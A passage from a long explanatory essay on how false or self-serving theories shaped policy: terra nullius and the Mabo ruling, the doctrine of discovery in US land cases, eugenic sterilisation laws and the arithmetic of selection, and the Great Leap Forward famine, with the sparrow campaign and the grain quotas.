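The government could have changed course with less disruption than landowners claimed by keeping existing titles and recognising Aboriginal ownership of all the land it had not yet granted. But it counted on revenue from selling and leasing that land. It could also have paid compensation, as Parliament was doing for slave owners in the 1830s. Earl Grey, colonial secretary in the late 1840s, called the debt to Aboriginal people "a moral obligation of the most sacred kind", but no government paid it.

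### What Mabo changed

The case that ended the doctrine came from the Murray Islands, which cover about nine square kilometres in the Torres Strait. The Meriam people who live there gardened plots that passed from father to son, and a British captain reported in 1882 that they refused to sell at any price. By Vattel's reasoning, they should have counted as owners. Queensland nevertheless relied on the rule without its original justification, arguing that the Crown had become the full owner of every plot when it annexed the islands in 1879.

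In the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), six of seven judges rejected Queensland's argument. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, called the basis of the old theory "false in fact and unacceptable in our society". But he also said that judges could not adopt a fairer rule if it would "fracture the skeleton of principle" that held the law together, and that they had to ask whether overturning a rule would cause disturbance out of proportion to the benefit.

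He solved this by distinguishing *radical title* from ownership, which earlier judges had treated as the same thing. When the Crown acquired sovereignty, it gained radical title, the ultimate title that allows a government to grant land to others. It did not gain ownership of land that people already held under their own laws. Their rights to that land, which the court called native title, continued until the Crown did something inconsistent with them.

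This reasoning removed the false premise but left existing titles in force. Under Brennan's judgment, a valid grant of freehold, the ordinary form of ownership for a house or farm, had permanently extinguished native title, as had roads, railways and other permanent public works. Leases had also extinguished it, though the court held in 1996 that grazing leases do not necessarily do so. Native title could survive on Crown land that nobody had granted or built on, and in places such as national parks. A mineral exploration permit did not necessarily end it.

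The judges divided four to three over whether the Crown owed compensation for native title it had already extinguished. The majority held that the Crown did no wrong by granting land inconsistently with native title and owed no damages for it, except where the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975 applied. Parliament then passed the Native Title Act in 1993, which set up a process for claiming native title and confirmed grants since 1975 that the judgment had put in doubt. In 2025 the High Court widened the scope for compensation somewhat, holding that the federal government may owe it for native title extinguished in the Northern Territory after 1911.

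As Lavery (2015) points out, the court rejected the enlarged notion of terra nullius as a rule of property but kept it as the basis for Britain's claim to sovereignty. It did not reconsider that claim because, Brennan reasoned, no domestic court can review a state's acquisition of territory.

By the 2020s courts had recognised some form of native title over more than a third of the continent, mostly in the thinly settled north, centre and west, where colonists had wanted the land least. The Murray Islands had never had a permanent settler population, so hardly anyone stood to lose by the ruling. Claimants must also show that their people have kept up their traditional laws and customs since Britain took sovereignty. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray River in the farming south-east, failed that test in the High Court in 2002, so the disruption that followed their dispossession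 left them without the proof they needed to reverse it. Even in the successful Murray Islands case, Mabo and two of the other four original plaintiffs died before the judgment, according to the case note *Eddie Mabo v The State of Queensland* (1993).

### Why the same empire bought land elsewhere

A British proclamation of 1763 recognised Indian ownership of land in North America. In the 1780s, British officials looking for a place to send convicts tried to acquire an island in the Gambia River. They agreed on a rent of £7 10s a year, but other chiefs objected, and their consent cost a further £375 in goods. In 1840 Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in New Zealand. Although the same government dealt with all these places, they are an imperfect comparison with Australia, because Aboriginal Australians differed from the other peoples in several ways at once.

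Banner attributes much of the policy to ideas. He suggests that the British might have recognised Aboriginal property if they had known more about Aboriginal life at the start. Cook's orders support him, because they required the consent of peoples whose strength nobody in London could know, and officials dropped that requirement only after reading that the country was nearly empty. But the policy did not change when Phillip corrected the population figures, even though he did so almost at once, before there were many land titles to protect.

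Military strength explains more of the pattern. Henry Knox, the first United States secretary of war, advised Congress to extinguish Indian claims with a small payment because fighting would cost far more. The United States later bought land from nomadic peoples of the Great Plains, so a lack of farms did not rule out purchase where the owners could fight. Before colonizing Australia, the government asked Banks whether the natives would obstruct a landing of 500 men, and he answered "Certainly not". It also mattered who arrived first. The first colonists in North America and New Zealand came in small, weak groups and had to buy land, while the first in Australia came with a government fleet.

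Political organisation probably affected whether the British made treaties, because a treaty needs someone to sign it, and Māori had chiefs whom the British recognised. But officials could get round the lack of a chief when they wanted to. A visitor to the Murray Islands in the 1830s reported that the people acknowledged no chief. In 1878 a Queensland magistrate advised them to choose one, and then dealt with him.

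The evidence suggests that officials used the theory of property to justify taking the land, and that Aboriginal military weakness made this easy to do. With a better theory, Britain might well have bought Australia cheaply, but Aboriginal people might still have been left with little land. Indian tribes in the United States held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, after Congress had broken up reservations into private plots and opened the surplus to settlers. Māori had a treaty that promised them undisturbed possession, yet by 1939 they held only about 9 per cent of the North Island. War, confiscation, debt and pressure to sell had much the same effect there as terra nullius had in Australia. Recognition mainly preserved a written promise. New Zealand's government has paid settlements for breaches of the treaty since the late twentieth century, whereas Aboriginal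 Australians had no comparable document to sue on.

### Discovery and reliance in the United States

American courts used a different premise, the *doctrine of discovery*, which gave the European nation that first reached a territory the sole right to acquire it from its inhabitants. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side claimed land in Illinois that private speculators had bought from Indian tribes in the 1770s, and the other claimed it through a later sale by the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the government's buyer. He held that Indians kept a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government that held the discoverer's title. With no competing bidders, the government could largely set the price. As in *Cooper v Stuart*, the people whose rights the court was defining took no part in the case.

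Marshall called it an extravagant pretension to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest, but he wrote that a court could no longer question the principle "if the property of the great mass of the community originates in it". Glenelg made the same argument thirteen years later. Even so, the case left Indians with more than Aboriginal Australians had before 1992, because Marshall accepted that Indians had a legal claim to stay on their land. In 1985 an Australian judge complained that his country's law had still not retreated as far from injustice as Marshall had.

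A treaty of 1788 left the Oneida Nation of New York about 300,000 acres. New York then bought most of this land, although from 1790 federal law forbade such purchases without federal approval. By 1920 the Oneidas had 32 acres. In the 1990s they began buying back some of the land on the open market. They argued that these parcels were once again under tribal sovereignty, so the city of Sherrill could not tax them.

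In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by eight votes to one. It relied on *laches*, a rule against claimants who wait too long, as well as the tribe's long acquiescence and how impractical it would be to undo two centuries of state government. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the Oneidas could not revive "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". No one in Sherrill would have lost a house if the tribe had won, because it had paid for the parcels. The court gave weight instead to neighbours and local governments, who expected local taxation and regulation of the area to continue. The charge of delay was also harsh, because federal courts had not agreed to hear such claims until 1974.

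Within months, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, extended the reasoning in *Sherrill* to a claim for possession of land and threw out an award of about $248 million to the Cayuga Nation. It later dismissed the Oneidas' own claims, which covered more than 250,000 acres, according to the State of New York's *Brief in Opposition*. *Sherrill* still allowed the federal government to take land into trust for a tribe, which exempts the land from local taxes. The government did this for about 13,000 acres of Oneida land in 2014. The loss was therefore partly reversible, but at the government's discretion and for a small fraction of the land the tribe had claimed.

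### What repudiation has restored

On 30 March 2023 two Vatican departments issued a joint statement repudiating the doctrine of discovery, which indigenous groups had requested for decades. They said the doctrine was not part of Catholic teaching and that the fifteenth-century papal decrees behind it had not adequately reflected the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples. The statement did not change anyone's title to land. Marshall had based his ruling in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* on the practice of European governments and on the property that Americans already held, so the Vatican's statement did not affect its legal basis, and the ruling remains law.

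Australian governments have done more than make statements, but what they have done can be reversed. In November 2025 Victoria signed the first treaty between an Australian government and First Peoples. Harry Hobbs explains in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty* that it committed the state to truth-telling, accountability and further treaty-making. The accompanying statute created Gellung Warl, a First Peoples' institution with an elected assembly, a body to monitor the government and another to continue the truth-telling. The treaty did not take back any private land.

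A year later the opposition won the state election by a landslide. *What Now for Victoria's Treaty?* (Pakana) reports that it has committed to repealing the treaty legislation within its first 100 days. The new premier, Jess Wilson, says that repeal will save $1 billion over ten years and that she wants to concentrate on health, education and justice. *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room* (Brennan, 2026) notes that her figure leaves out the cost of the department she plans to set up instead. Gellung Warl (2026) has offered to work with her, calling the treaty "an act of unity and peace". Queensland's new government had already introduced a bill in November 2024 to repeal that state's Path to Treaty Act (Brennan, 2024, *Queensland government shuts down truth-telling Inquiry*).

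In early December 2026 the Victorian treaty was still in force, but a simple majority in Parliament can end it, because few people have yet arranged their property or businesses around it. Neither side proposes to reopen the freehold titles around Port Phillip Bay, which descend from grants that the Crown made after it annulled Batman's purchase.

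## Theories of heredity and forced sterilisation

Surgical sterilisation is hard to reverse. During the twentieth century, doctors in the United States, Germany, Sweden and Japan sterilised more than half a million people, many of them by force, under laws inspired by *eugenics*, the project of improving a population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Much of the genetics behind the laws was wrong, and critics pointed this out early. It is less clear that these errors caused the operations, because institutions also wanted to save money, and many advocates thought disabled people should not be parents whatever the cause of their disability.

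### How "feeblemindedness" became a gene

Officials applied the loosely defined label "feebleminded" to people with severe intellectual disabilities, but also to slow pupils, petty criminals and unmarried mothers. From about 1910 the psychologist Henry Goddard, who directed research at a school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, published family trees that he took to show that feeblemindedness was a Mendelian *recessive* trait. On this theory, people are feebleminded only if they inherit a faulty gene from both parents. A carrier, who has only one copy of the gene, seems normal but passes it to half of his or her children on average.

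Goddard's fieldworkers classified relatives, some of them long dead, from short visits and neighbours' memories. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) notes that later scholars found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication throughout his research. At the time, *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, called the research by far the most noteworthy work of the past year and said readers could draw their own conclusions from its 327 pedigrees. *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* (Duggan, 1915) repeated as fact that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feebleminded.

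Geneticists trusted Goddard too. Edward East of Harvard cited him in 1917 for the claim that feeblemindedness was recessive, and Reginald Punnett of Cambridge relied on East. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote to correct Punnett, took some of his data from Goddard. Much of the evidence behind the theory's apparent support from eminent scientists came from the same family trees.

### Buck v. Bell and the sterilisation laws

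Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, but courts struck down several of the early state laws. In 1922 Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre on Long Island, published a model statute that provided for hearings and appeals, which he hoped would help it survive a legal challenge. It covered the "socially inadequate", among whom he counted blind and deaf people, orphans and paupers. Virginia passed a narrower law based on this model in 1924, and its officials looked for someone whose case they could use to test it in court.

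Officials at Virginia's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded chose Carrie Buck to test the state's sterilisation law. Her foster parents had sent her there at seventeen, after she became pregnant. She later said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her. Buck's mother, Emma, already lived at the colony, and a social worker testified that Carrie's baby, Vivian, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". The eugenicist Harry Laughlin supplied written evidence about the family without having met them. Buck's lawyer, who had once sat on the colony's board, called no witnesses.

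In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state that could require vaccination could also require sterilisation, to keep the country from being "swamped with incompetence". He added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

Surgeons sterilised Carrie Buck that October. Her daughter Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died at eight, and people who met Carrie later in life saw no sign of intellectual disability. Surgeons also sterilised Carrie's sister Doris, but told her they were operating on her appendix. Doris tried for years to have children and learned the truth only around 1980.

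American states had sterilised about 8,500 people by the start of 1928, and they sterilised many more once the court had removed the legal doubt. Other countries passed their own laws.

| Country | Period of the laws | People sterilised (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s, in more than 30 states | over 60,000 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | about 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | about 63,000 |
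| Japan | 1948–1996 | about 25,000 |

The totals include operations involving different degrees of force. Germany's law, which borrowed from Laughlin's model, set up special courts of doctors and judges that could order surgery against a person's will. Several thousand people, mostly women, died from the operations, and from 1939 the regime murdered disabled patients. Sweden's total includes many women who wanted to be sterilised, and people who agreed because officials made it a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. In Japan, about 16,500 of the operations took place without consent.

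### The selection arithmetic

Even if Goddard had been right, sterilisation would have worked very slowly. Suppose that a share q of all copies of the gene are faulty and the remaining p = 1 − q are normal, and that people choose partners without regard to it. Then p² of the population have no faulty copy, 2pq are carriers and q² have the condition. Suppose next that the state stops everyone with the condition from having children. The parents of the next generation are the remaining p² + 2pq = p(1 + q). Half of the carriers' copies are faulty, so the faulty share in the next generation is

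q₁ = pq / p(1 + q) = q / (1 + q).

Taking the reciprocal of each side gives 1/q₁ = 1/q + 1. Every generation of perfect enforcement therefore adds one to 1/q, and getting from q₀ to qₙ takes

n = 1/qₙ − 1/q₀ generations.

If one person in 100 has the condition, q₀ is 1/10. Reducing the frequency of the condition to one person in 10,000, where q is 1/100, takes 100 − 10 = 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years. Reducing it to one in 100,000, where q is about 1/316, takes about 306 generations.

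| People with the condition | Faulty copies held by carriers | Fall in cases after one generation | Generations to cut cases tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 6% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 2% | 216 |

Sterilisation slows down as the condition gets rarer because almost all the remaining copies are in carriers, whom nobody could then identify.

Punnett published this result in 1917, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Starting from East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, he wrote that it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the rate to one in 100,000. The formula gives 298 generations. Opponents of sterilisation quoted him for years. But Punnett was a committed eugenicist, and he concluded that the movement needed a way to find the carriers and restrict them too.

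Fisher replied in 1924 with the same formula. If one person in 100 has the condition, one generation of sterilisation reduces the frequency of the faulty copy, q, from 0.1 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. The proportion of people with the condition, q², then falls from 1 per cent to 0.826 per cent, a drop of 17.4 per cent. After three generations the drop is 41 per cent. Fisher added that feebleminded people tended to marry one another, so more of the faulty copies would be in people who had the condition and could be sterilised under the law.

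Punnett had calculated how long it would take to make the condition very rare, whereas Fisher had calculated how much it would decline in the first few generations. Fisher's result also depended on the incidence he assumed at the start. With East's figure of 3 in 1,000, the decline in the first generation would be only about 10 per cent.

*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article and then, in late 1930, dropped his number from its pamphlet. Doctors who worked in institutions had attacked the number. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called it an "absurdity" because only about 5 per cent of people certified as mentally deficient had certified parents. If the condition were recessive and affected one person in 100, the figure should have been about 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The comparison is rough,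 because some parents with the condition were not certified, but it suggests that most cases had some other cause. In 1938 Lionel Penrose published a survey of patients at Colchester that found a great variety of genetic and environmental causes.

The mistake was avoidable. David Heron, a statistician who supported eugenics, had exposed technical flaws in the American family studies in 1913–14, long before *Buck v. Bell*.

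### Why the corrections changed so little

In 1912 Charles Davenport, then the leading American geneticist, predicted that segregating "defectives" for one generation would reduce the next crop "to practically nothing". Within about ten years informed eugenicists had dropped this prediction, but they kept their policy, as the historian of science Diane Paul points out in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001). H. S. Jennings, who did much to explain the arithmetic to the public, wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940, well after Punnett's calculation. On the reversal test, this counts against the theory of heredity, at least among people who already wanted sterilisation, because they still wanted it after learning that it would work slowly.

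Paul finds considerable evidence that advocates of the laws generally did not care whether feeblemindedness came from heredity or upbringing. They thought that feebleminded people made bad parents and that keeping them in institutions cost too much. Most American eugenicists had preferred to confine people through their childbearing years, but opinion moved towards surgery during the Depression, when institutions could save public money by sterilising patients and sending them home. Holmes had already made a similar argument in 1927, writing that Virginia could safely discharge people who were unable to have children, and that they might then support themselves.

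Cost explains the timing of forced sterilisation better than genetics does, and it also explains why a change in genetic theory made so little difference. Under China's later birth limits, officials coerced people into sterilisation mainly to hold down the population, which shows that a government can do this without a theory of feeblemindedness. But cost does not explain why officials felt entitled to sterilise poor or disabled patients when they would not have sterilised other costly groups, such as elderly men or wounded soldiers. They also had to believe that these patients' wish for children mattered very little.

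Paul is cautious about her argument because she had looked mainly at geneticists, who may not have been typical, and because scientific findings can take decades to affect practice. By the 1970s many people did treat Punnett's arithmetic as proof that eugenics was futile. She thinks they did so because they had come to value individual rights, which gave an old theorem new significance.

### Why Britain never passed a law

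Britain had the same science, some of the movement's ablest advocates, and the same financial motive. *The Sterilization of Mental Defectives*, a British article from the 1920s, described "defectives" as "an ever growing financial burden". In July 1931, during the Depression, the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the House of Commons to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of people certified as mentally deficient. The Commons refused by 167 votes to 89, with Labour members casting 130 of the votes against. A government committee chaired by Sir Laurence Brock studied the question from 1932 to 1934 and recommended voluntary sterilisation, but no government brought in a bill.

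Together, the theory and the cost motive were evidently not enough to pass a sterilisation law at Westminster. Opponents doubted that the people concerned could give real consent, and many Labour members suspected that the measure was aimed at the poor. The doctors' resistance had also weakened the scientific case. Political structure probably mattered too, because American eugenicists who lost in one state could try another, whereas a defeat at Westminster settled the matter for most of Britain.

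In *Degeneration, Protestantism and Social Democracy*, Sevelsted quotes the historian Frank Dikötter's view that open democracies with a vibrant civil society, such as Britain and the Netherlands, were less inclined to extreme eugenics than authoritarian states. Sweden and the United States are exceptions, since both were democracies that carried out forced sterilisation.

The comparison is imperfect because Britain never seriously considered a compulsory law and had another way to act on the same beliefs. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed officials to indefinitely confine people they judged feebleminded, and the years those people lost also could not be restored. The Eugenics Society also arranged some private sterilisations for people who requested them. Its members paid for a man with an inherited deformity of the hands and feet to have the operation in February 1931. His consent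 seems to have been genuine, and the society hoped to use his story to answer the objection that had hurt its bill.

### If the genetics had been right

Huntington's disease is a better case than feeblemindedness for judging whether forced sterilisation is wrong even when the genetics behind it is right. The disease destroys the brain in middle age. A single faulty copy of one gene causes it, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Germany's 1933 sterilisation law listed Huntington's, and the genetics was broadly correct in that case. If everyone with the faulty gene remained childless, the disease would almost disappear in a generation. Most people today would still think it wrong to sterilise them by force, because having children is too important to them to be taken away for the sake of a public health target. If that view is right, better genetics would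 not have made the programmes acceptable.

Even when the genetics was correct, sterilisation was not always a sensible remedy. Phenylketonuria, which Penrose studied in the 1930s, is a recessive condition that causes intellectual disability. It affects about one person in 10,000 in European populations, so by the arithmetic above, one generation of sterilisation would have reduced its frequency by about 2 per cent. In the 1950s doctors found that a special diet from infancy prevents most of the damage.

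Fisher understood heredity very well and still made the moral mistake. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, stress that the sterilisation policy he supported in Britain was voluntary. Yet Aylward and colleagues report that in 1948, writing in support of Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist with Nazi ties, Fisher said the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock".

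### Buchanan's argument about false beliefs

Allen Buchanan gives the factual errors a larger role. His main example in *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* (2007) is eugenics. He argues that many eugenicists believed in individual rights but misapplied them, whereas the usual diagnosis is that they gave up rights for the good of society and that the remedy is a firmer commitment to rights. He notes that ordinary morality lets a government override rights in a catastrophe, lets people defend themselves against a threat, and gives some rights only to those with certain capacities. Someone who believed that hereditary defectives were about to overwhelm society, or that they barely counted as persons, could support sterilisation without giving up any of these principles.

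Few people could check such beliefs themselves. They relied on doctors, professors and courts, as everyone must, and those institutions gave bad science undeserved authority. In *Philosophy and public policy* (2009), Buchanan calls this the "subversion of morality" by false factual beliefs. He concludes that ethics should include *social moral epistemology*, the study of how institutions spread or correct the beliefs that moral judgement depends on. This would cover, for example, how a society decides whom to treat as an expert and how laypeople can avoid trusting the wrong experts.

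Much of *Buck v. Bell* fits this account. Holmes accepted a diagnosis he could not check, and his comparison with vaccination made sterilisation look like an ordinary measure against a public danger.

Philosophers raise several objections to Buchanan's 2007 article in the University at Buffalo's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*. Phil Reed doubts that eugenicists believed they faced a catastrophe. They said so, but this may have been a rationalisation, and people so quick to declare an emergency may not take rights seriously. He also thinks that overriding rights for a great public benefit is still utilitarian reasoning. Stephen Kershnar objects that Buchanan never shows that closer attention to institutions would have produced better judgements. Somebody would have to decide which research needs extra scrutiny, and that person may be as biased as the eugenicists.

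Kershnar also defends sterilising people with very severe cognitive disabilities, arguing that they cannot consent to pregnancy or look after a child. Another participant replies that the operation damages a healthy body, and that supervision or contraception could prevent pregnancy without it. Heredity is secondary to both arguments, so resolving the genetic questions would not end their disagreement.

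Paul's evidence raises another problem for Buchanan, because if many advocates did not care about heredity, correcting their beliefs about genetics would not have changed their moral views. His argument works better for judges, legislators and the public, who were less attached to the policy and might have refused to accept it if the experts had been less confident. The British case gives this some support. Doctors there publicly disputed the science, and Parliament rejected even a law allowing voluntary sterilisation, though the doctors' criticism was only one of the reasons.

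### Lobotomy

Lobotomy also relied on the authority of experts, but its advocates meant to help the patient. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz proposed that mental illness persisted because harmful thoughts had become fixed in the connections of the frontal lobes, and that cutting those connections would free the patient. He reported that most of his first twenty patients had recovered or improved, but he had followed them for only a few weeks or months. He won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Surgeons in the United States performed some 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies, which left many patients apathetic or childlike and killed some.

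Here too, critics had objected from the start. But mental hospitals were overcrowded and had few effective treatments, and a patient quieted by the operation was easier to manage or send home. Lobotomy declined quickly after the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine came into use in the mid-1950s. The drug gave hospitals another way to calm patients, and this probably did more to end the operation than the refutation of Moniz's theory.

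### Redress

The U.S. Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, although the states repealed or stopped using their sterilisation laws. Sweden began paying victims 175,000 kronor each in 1999. In Japan, where the law lasted until 1996, the Supreme Court ruled on 3 July 2024 that it had been unconstitutional and that the state was liable. The government argued that a twenty-year limit barred the claims, but the court held that applying the limit would be gravely unjust. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held the Oneidas' delay against them in the *Sherrill* case. Courts can grant compensation for sterilisation more easily because the state pays it and it doesn't affect anyone else's property.

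Parliament then passed a compensation law, and claims opened in January 2025. The law pays 15 million yen to each person sterilised and 5 million to eligible spouses, with smaller sums for other cases, including 2 million yen for a forced abortion. *旧優生保護法の補償審査* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the panel that reviews claims, gives results up to the end of September 2026. The government had received 2,847 claims of all kinds and approved 2,061. Only 933 of the approvals were for the full payment to people who had been sterilised, less than 4 per cent of the estimated 25,000.

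Many of the others have died. In many cases no record of the operation survives, so the panel accepts an account if it is plausible and not clearly unreasonable. In October 2026 it approved the full payment for eight people who had claimed on their own behalf, seven of them over seventy. Only 42 new claims of any kind arrived in September, and the deadline for claims is five years after the law took effect.

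## State plans built on false theories

Critics of the sterilisation laws could publish their objections, and in Britain they helped to defeat a bill. In the Soviet Union and in Mao Zedong's China, people who disputed a theory that the state had adopted could lose their jobs or their lives. A government that applies an untested theory to the whole country at once has no region left for comparison. If it also punishes critics, officials who see the theory failing have good reason to report success. The government then uses their false reports to plan the next year, and may not learn how bad things are until many people have died.

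In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. The party merged farms into communes, sent millions of farm workers to smelt steel and build dams, and imposed new farming methods based on bad biology. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other on record.

### Lysenko and close planting

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. He also held that plants of the same species do not compete. In 1948, with Stalin's backing, the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences made his doctrine official, and many geneticists lost their posts. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of his opponents, had died in prison five years earlier. Soviet advisers took the doctrine to China, where universities largely stopped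 teaching genetics in the early 1950s. The Chinese Communist Party let geneticists argue their case again from 1956, but Lysenko's ideas about planting remained part of farm policy.

In 1958 Mao issued eight rules for agriculture. One called for close planting, based on the false theory that seedlings of the same kind do not compete, so a farmer who sowed three times as many would harvest about three times as much. By common accounts, officials first tripled the usual density and then doubled it again. Much of the extra seed was wasted because crowded plants take light, water and nutrients from each other. Another rule called for deep ploughing, on the theory that looser soil would produce longer roots and bigger plants. Some communes dug down a metre or more, which took an enormous amount of labour and could bury the fertile topsoil. Leaders who expected large yields also thought they needed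 less land, and the area sown with grain fell by nearly a tenth between 1958 and 1959.

This mistake was avoidable. Farmers had been spacing rice seedlings for centuries, and any commune could have planted a crowded plot beside an ordinary one and weighed the results. But officials competed to report record harvests. In August 1958 the *People's Daily* announced that a cooperative in Macheng county had grown 36,956 jin of rice on one mu, or about 277 tonnes per hectare, roughly a hundred times an ordinary crop. The cooperative's members had moved ripe plants from other fields into a single plot. The government first put the country's 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, and later reduced the figure to 200 million. Such unreliable records make it hard to work out how much grain was lost to the new methods.

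### The sparrow campaign

In 1955 Chinese farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he added the birds to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but in spring and summer they also catch insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their chicks' diet. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to wipe out sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and had to bring the birds back from abroad. Zhu wanted more research first, but Mao went ahead. From the spring of 1958, millions of people smashed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

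Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimate what this did to harvests and death rates. Nobody had counted sparrows county by county before the campaign, so they used a model from ecology. It takes the soil, altitude, temperature and rainfall of places where birdwatchers have recently seen sparrows, and scores each county by how closely it matches them. The harvest figures come from 610 rural counties, whose local historians published them in the 1990s, when they had little reason to exaggerate. In simplified form, the equation for the harvest Y of county c in year t is

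Y(c,t) = β(t) × S(c) + φ(c) + λ(t) + ε(c,t).

Here S is the county's sparrow score, φ covers anything constant about the county, λ covers anything that affected all counties in the same year, and ε is whatever remains. β measures how much more the harvest had changed since 1957 in counties that suited sparrows. If killing sparrows did the damage, β should be near zero before 1958 and negative afterwards.

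The results fit that pattern fairly well. Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow score lost a further 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, showed no such fall. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, the same difference in score was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, against an average of 33.9. Adding up the effects across counties, Frank and colleagues attribute to the campaign 19.6 per cent of the lost crops and about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5 per cent of all deaths in the famine.

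The evidence that killing sparrows reduced harvests is stronger than the evidence that it raised deaths. Using the full sparrow score and pooling the years 1958 to 1961 gives an estimated effect on the death rate of 5.49 with a standard error of 7.89, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect is clear for 1960 alone, or when counties are simply divided into those above and below the median score. The national totals are also based on the assumption that counties unsuited to sparrows lost nothing, although locusts can fly from one county to the next, and no systematic records of insect outbreaks survive to check this. Sparrows may also have been common where officials pushed the rest of the Great Leap hardest, which could bias the estimates, but the main results hold up after controls for steel production, livestock and grain quotas. Two million deaths is a reasonable but rough estimate.

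Scientists eventually got the policy changed. In November 1959 the academy's party secretary, Zhang Jinfu, sent Mao a report with data on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. The birds recovered, and by about 1965 rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties had recovered too. This was one of the easiest errors of the Great Leap to correct, but the correction came in the spring when deaths peaked.

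### How many people died

The 6.5 per cent figure depends on an estimate of about 30 million deaths, which is in the middle of a wide range. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates by the demographers Ansley Coale (16.5 million) and Judith Banister (30 million) and the historian Frank Dikötter (45 million).

Each estimate counts deaths above the number expected in normal years. Researchers have to decide what death rate would have been normal and how many deaths to add for the many that local officials missed. China had roughly 660 million people, so raising the assumed true death rate by one per 1,000 adds about 660,000 deaths a year. Coale published his figure in 1981, before the 1982 census and fertility survey gave demographers a better way to reconstruct the missing births and deaths. Banister could use that material.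 Dikötter worked from party archives, which record higher numbers in many places. He counted deaths from 1958 to 1962 and included people whom officials had beaten to death.

### Grain procurement and official careers

A poor harvest does not have to cause a famine. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation. People starved because some rural areas had far too little. Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, a pattern they find only in the famine years.

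Their explanation is the way the state set its grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. They could not easily lower it when a harvest failed. Suppose that they mean to leave everyone 200 kilograms of grain, and that the harvest then turns out 20 per cent smaller than expected in both of two regions. (The numbers are invented.)

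| Kilograms per person | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 250 |
| Quota set in advance | 100 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 200 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 150 |

The fertile region grows more grain but ends up with less to eat, because a 20 per cent fall removes more grain from a larger harvest and the quota stays the same. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. It requires only a rigid quota system that adjusts to a poor harvest a year late, so it could operate even if nobody held a false theory of farming.

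Provincial leaders' ambition may have made the famine worse. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who had no vote and hoped for promotion, and concluded that career incentives rather than ideology drove excessive grain procurement. Its estimate that leaders' political rank explains 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate is not safe to rely on, because the journal that published it later warned that possible errors "make the core findings unreliable" (American Political Science Review, *Expression of Concern*, 2023), and the original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) had tested the idea again by comparing officials ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, and again found a difference in how much grain they took. The incentive was therefore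 probably real, but the number of deaths it caused is unknown.

### The share left for mistaken theory

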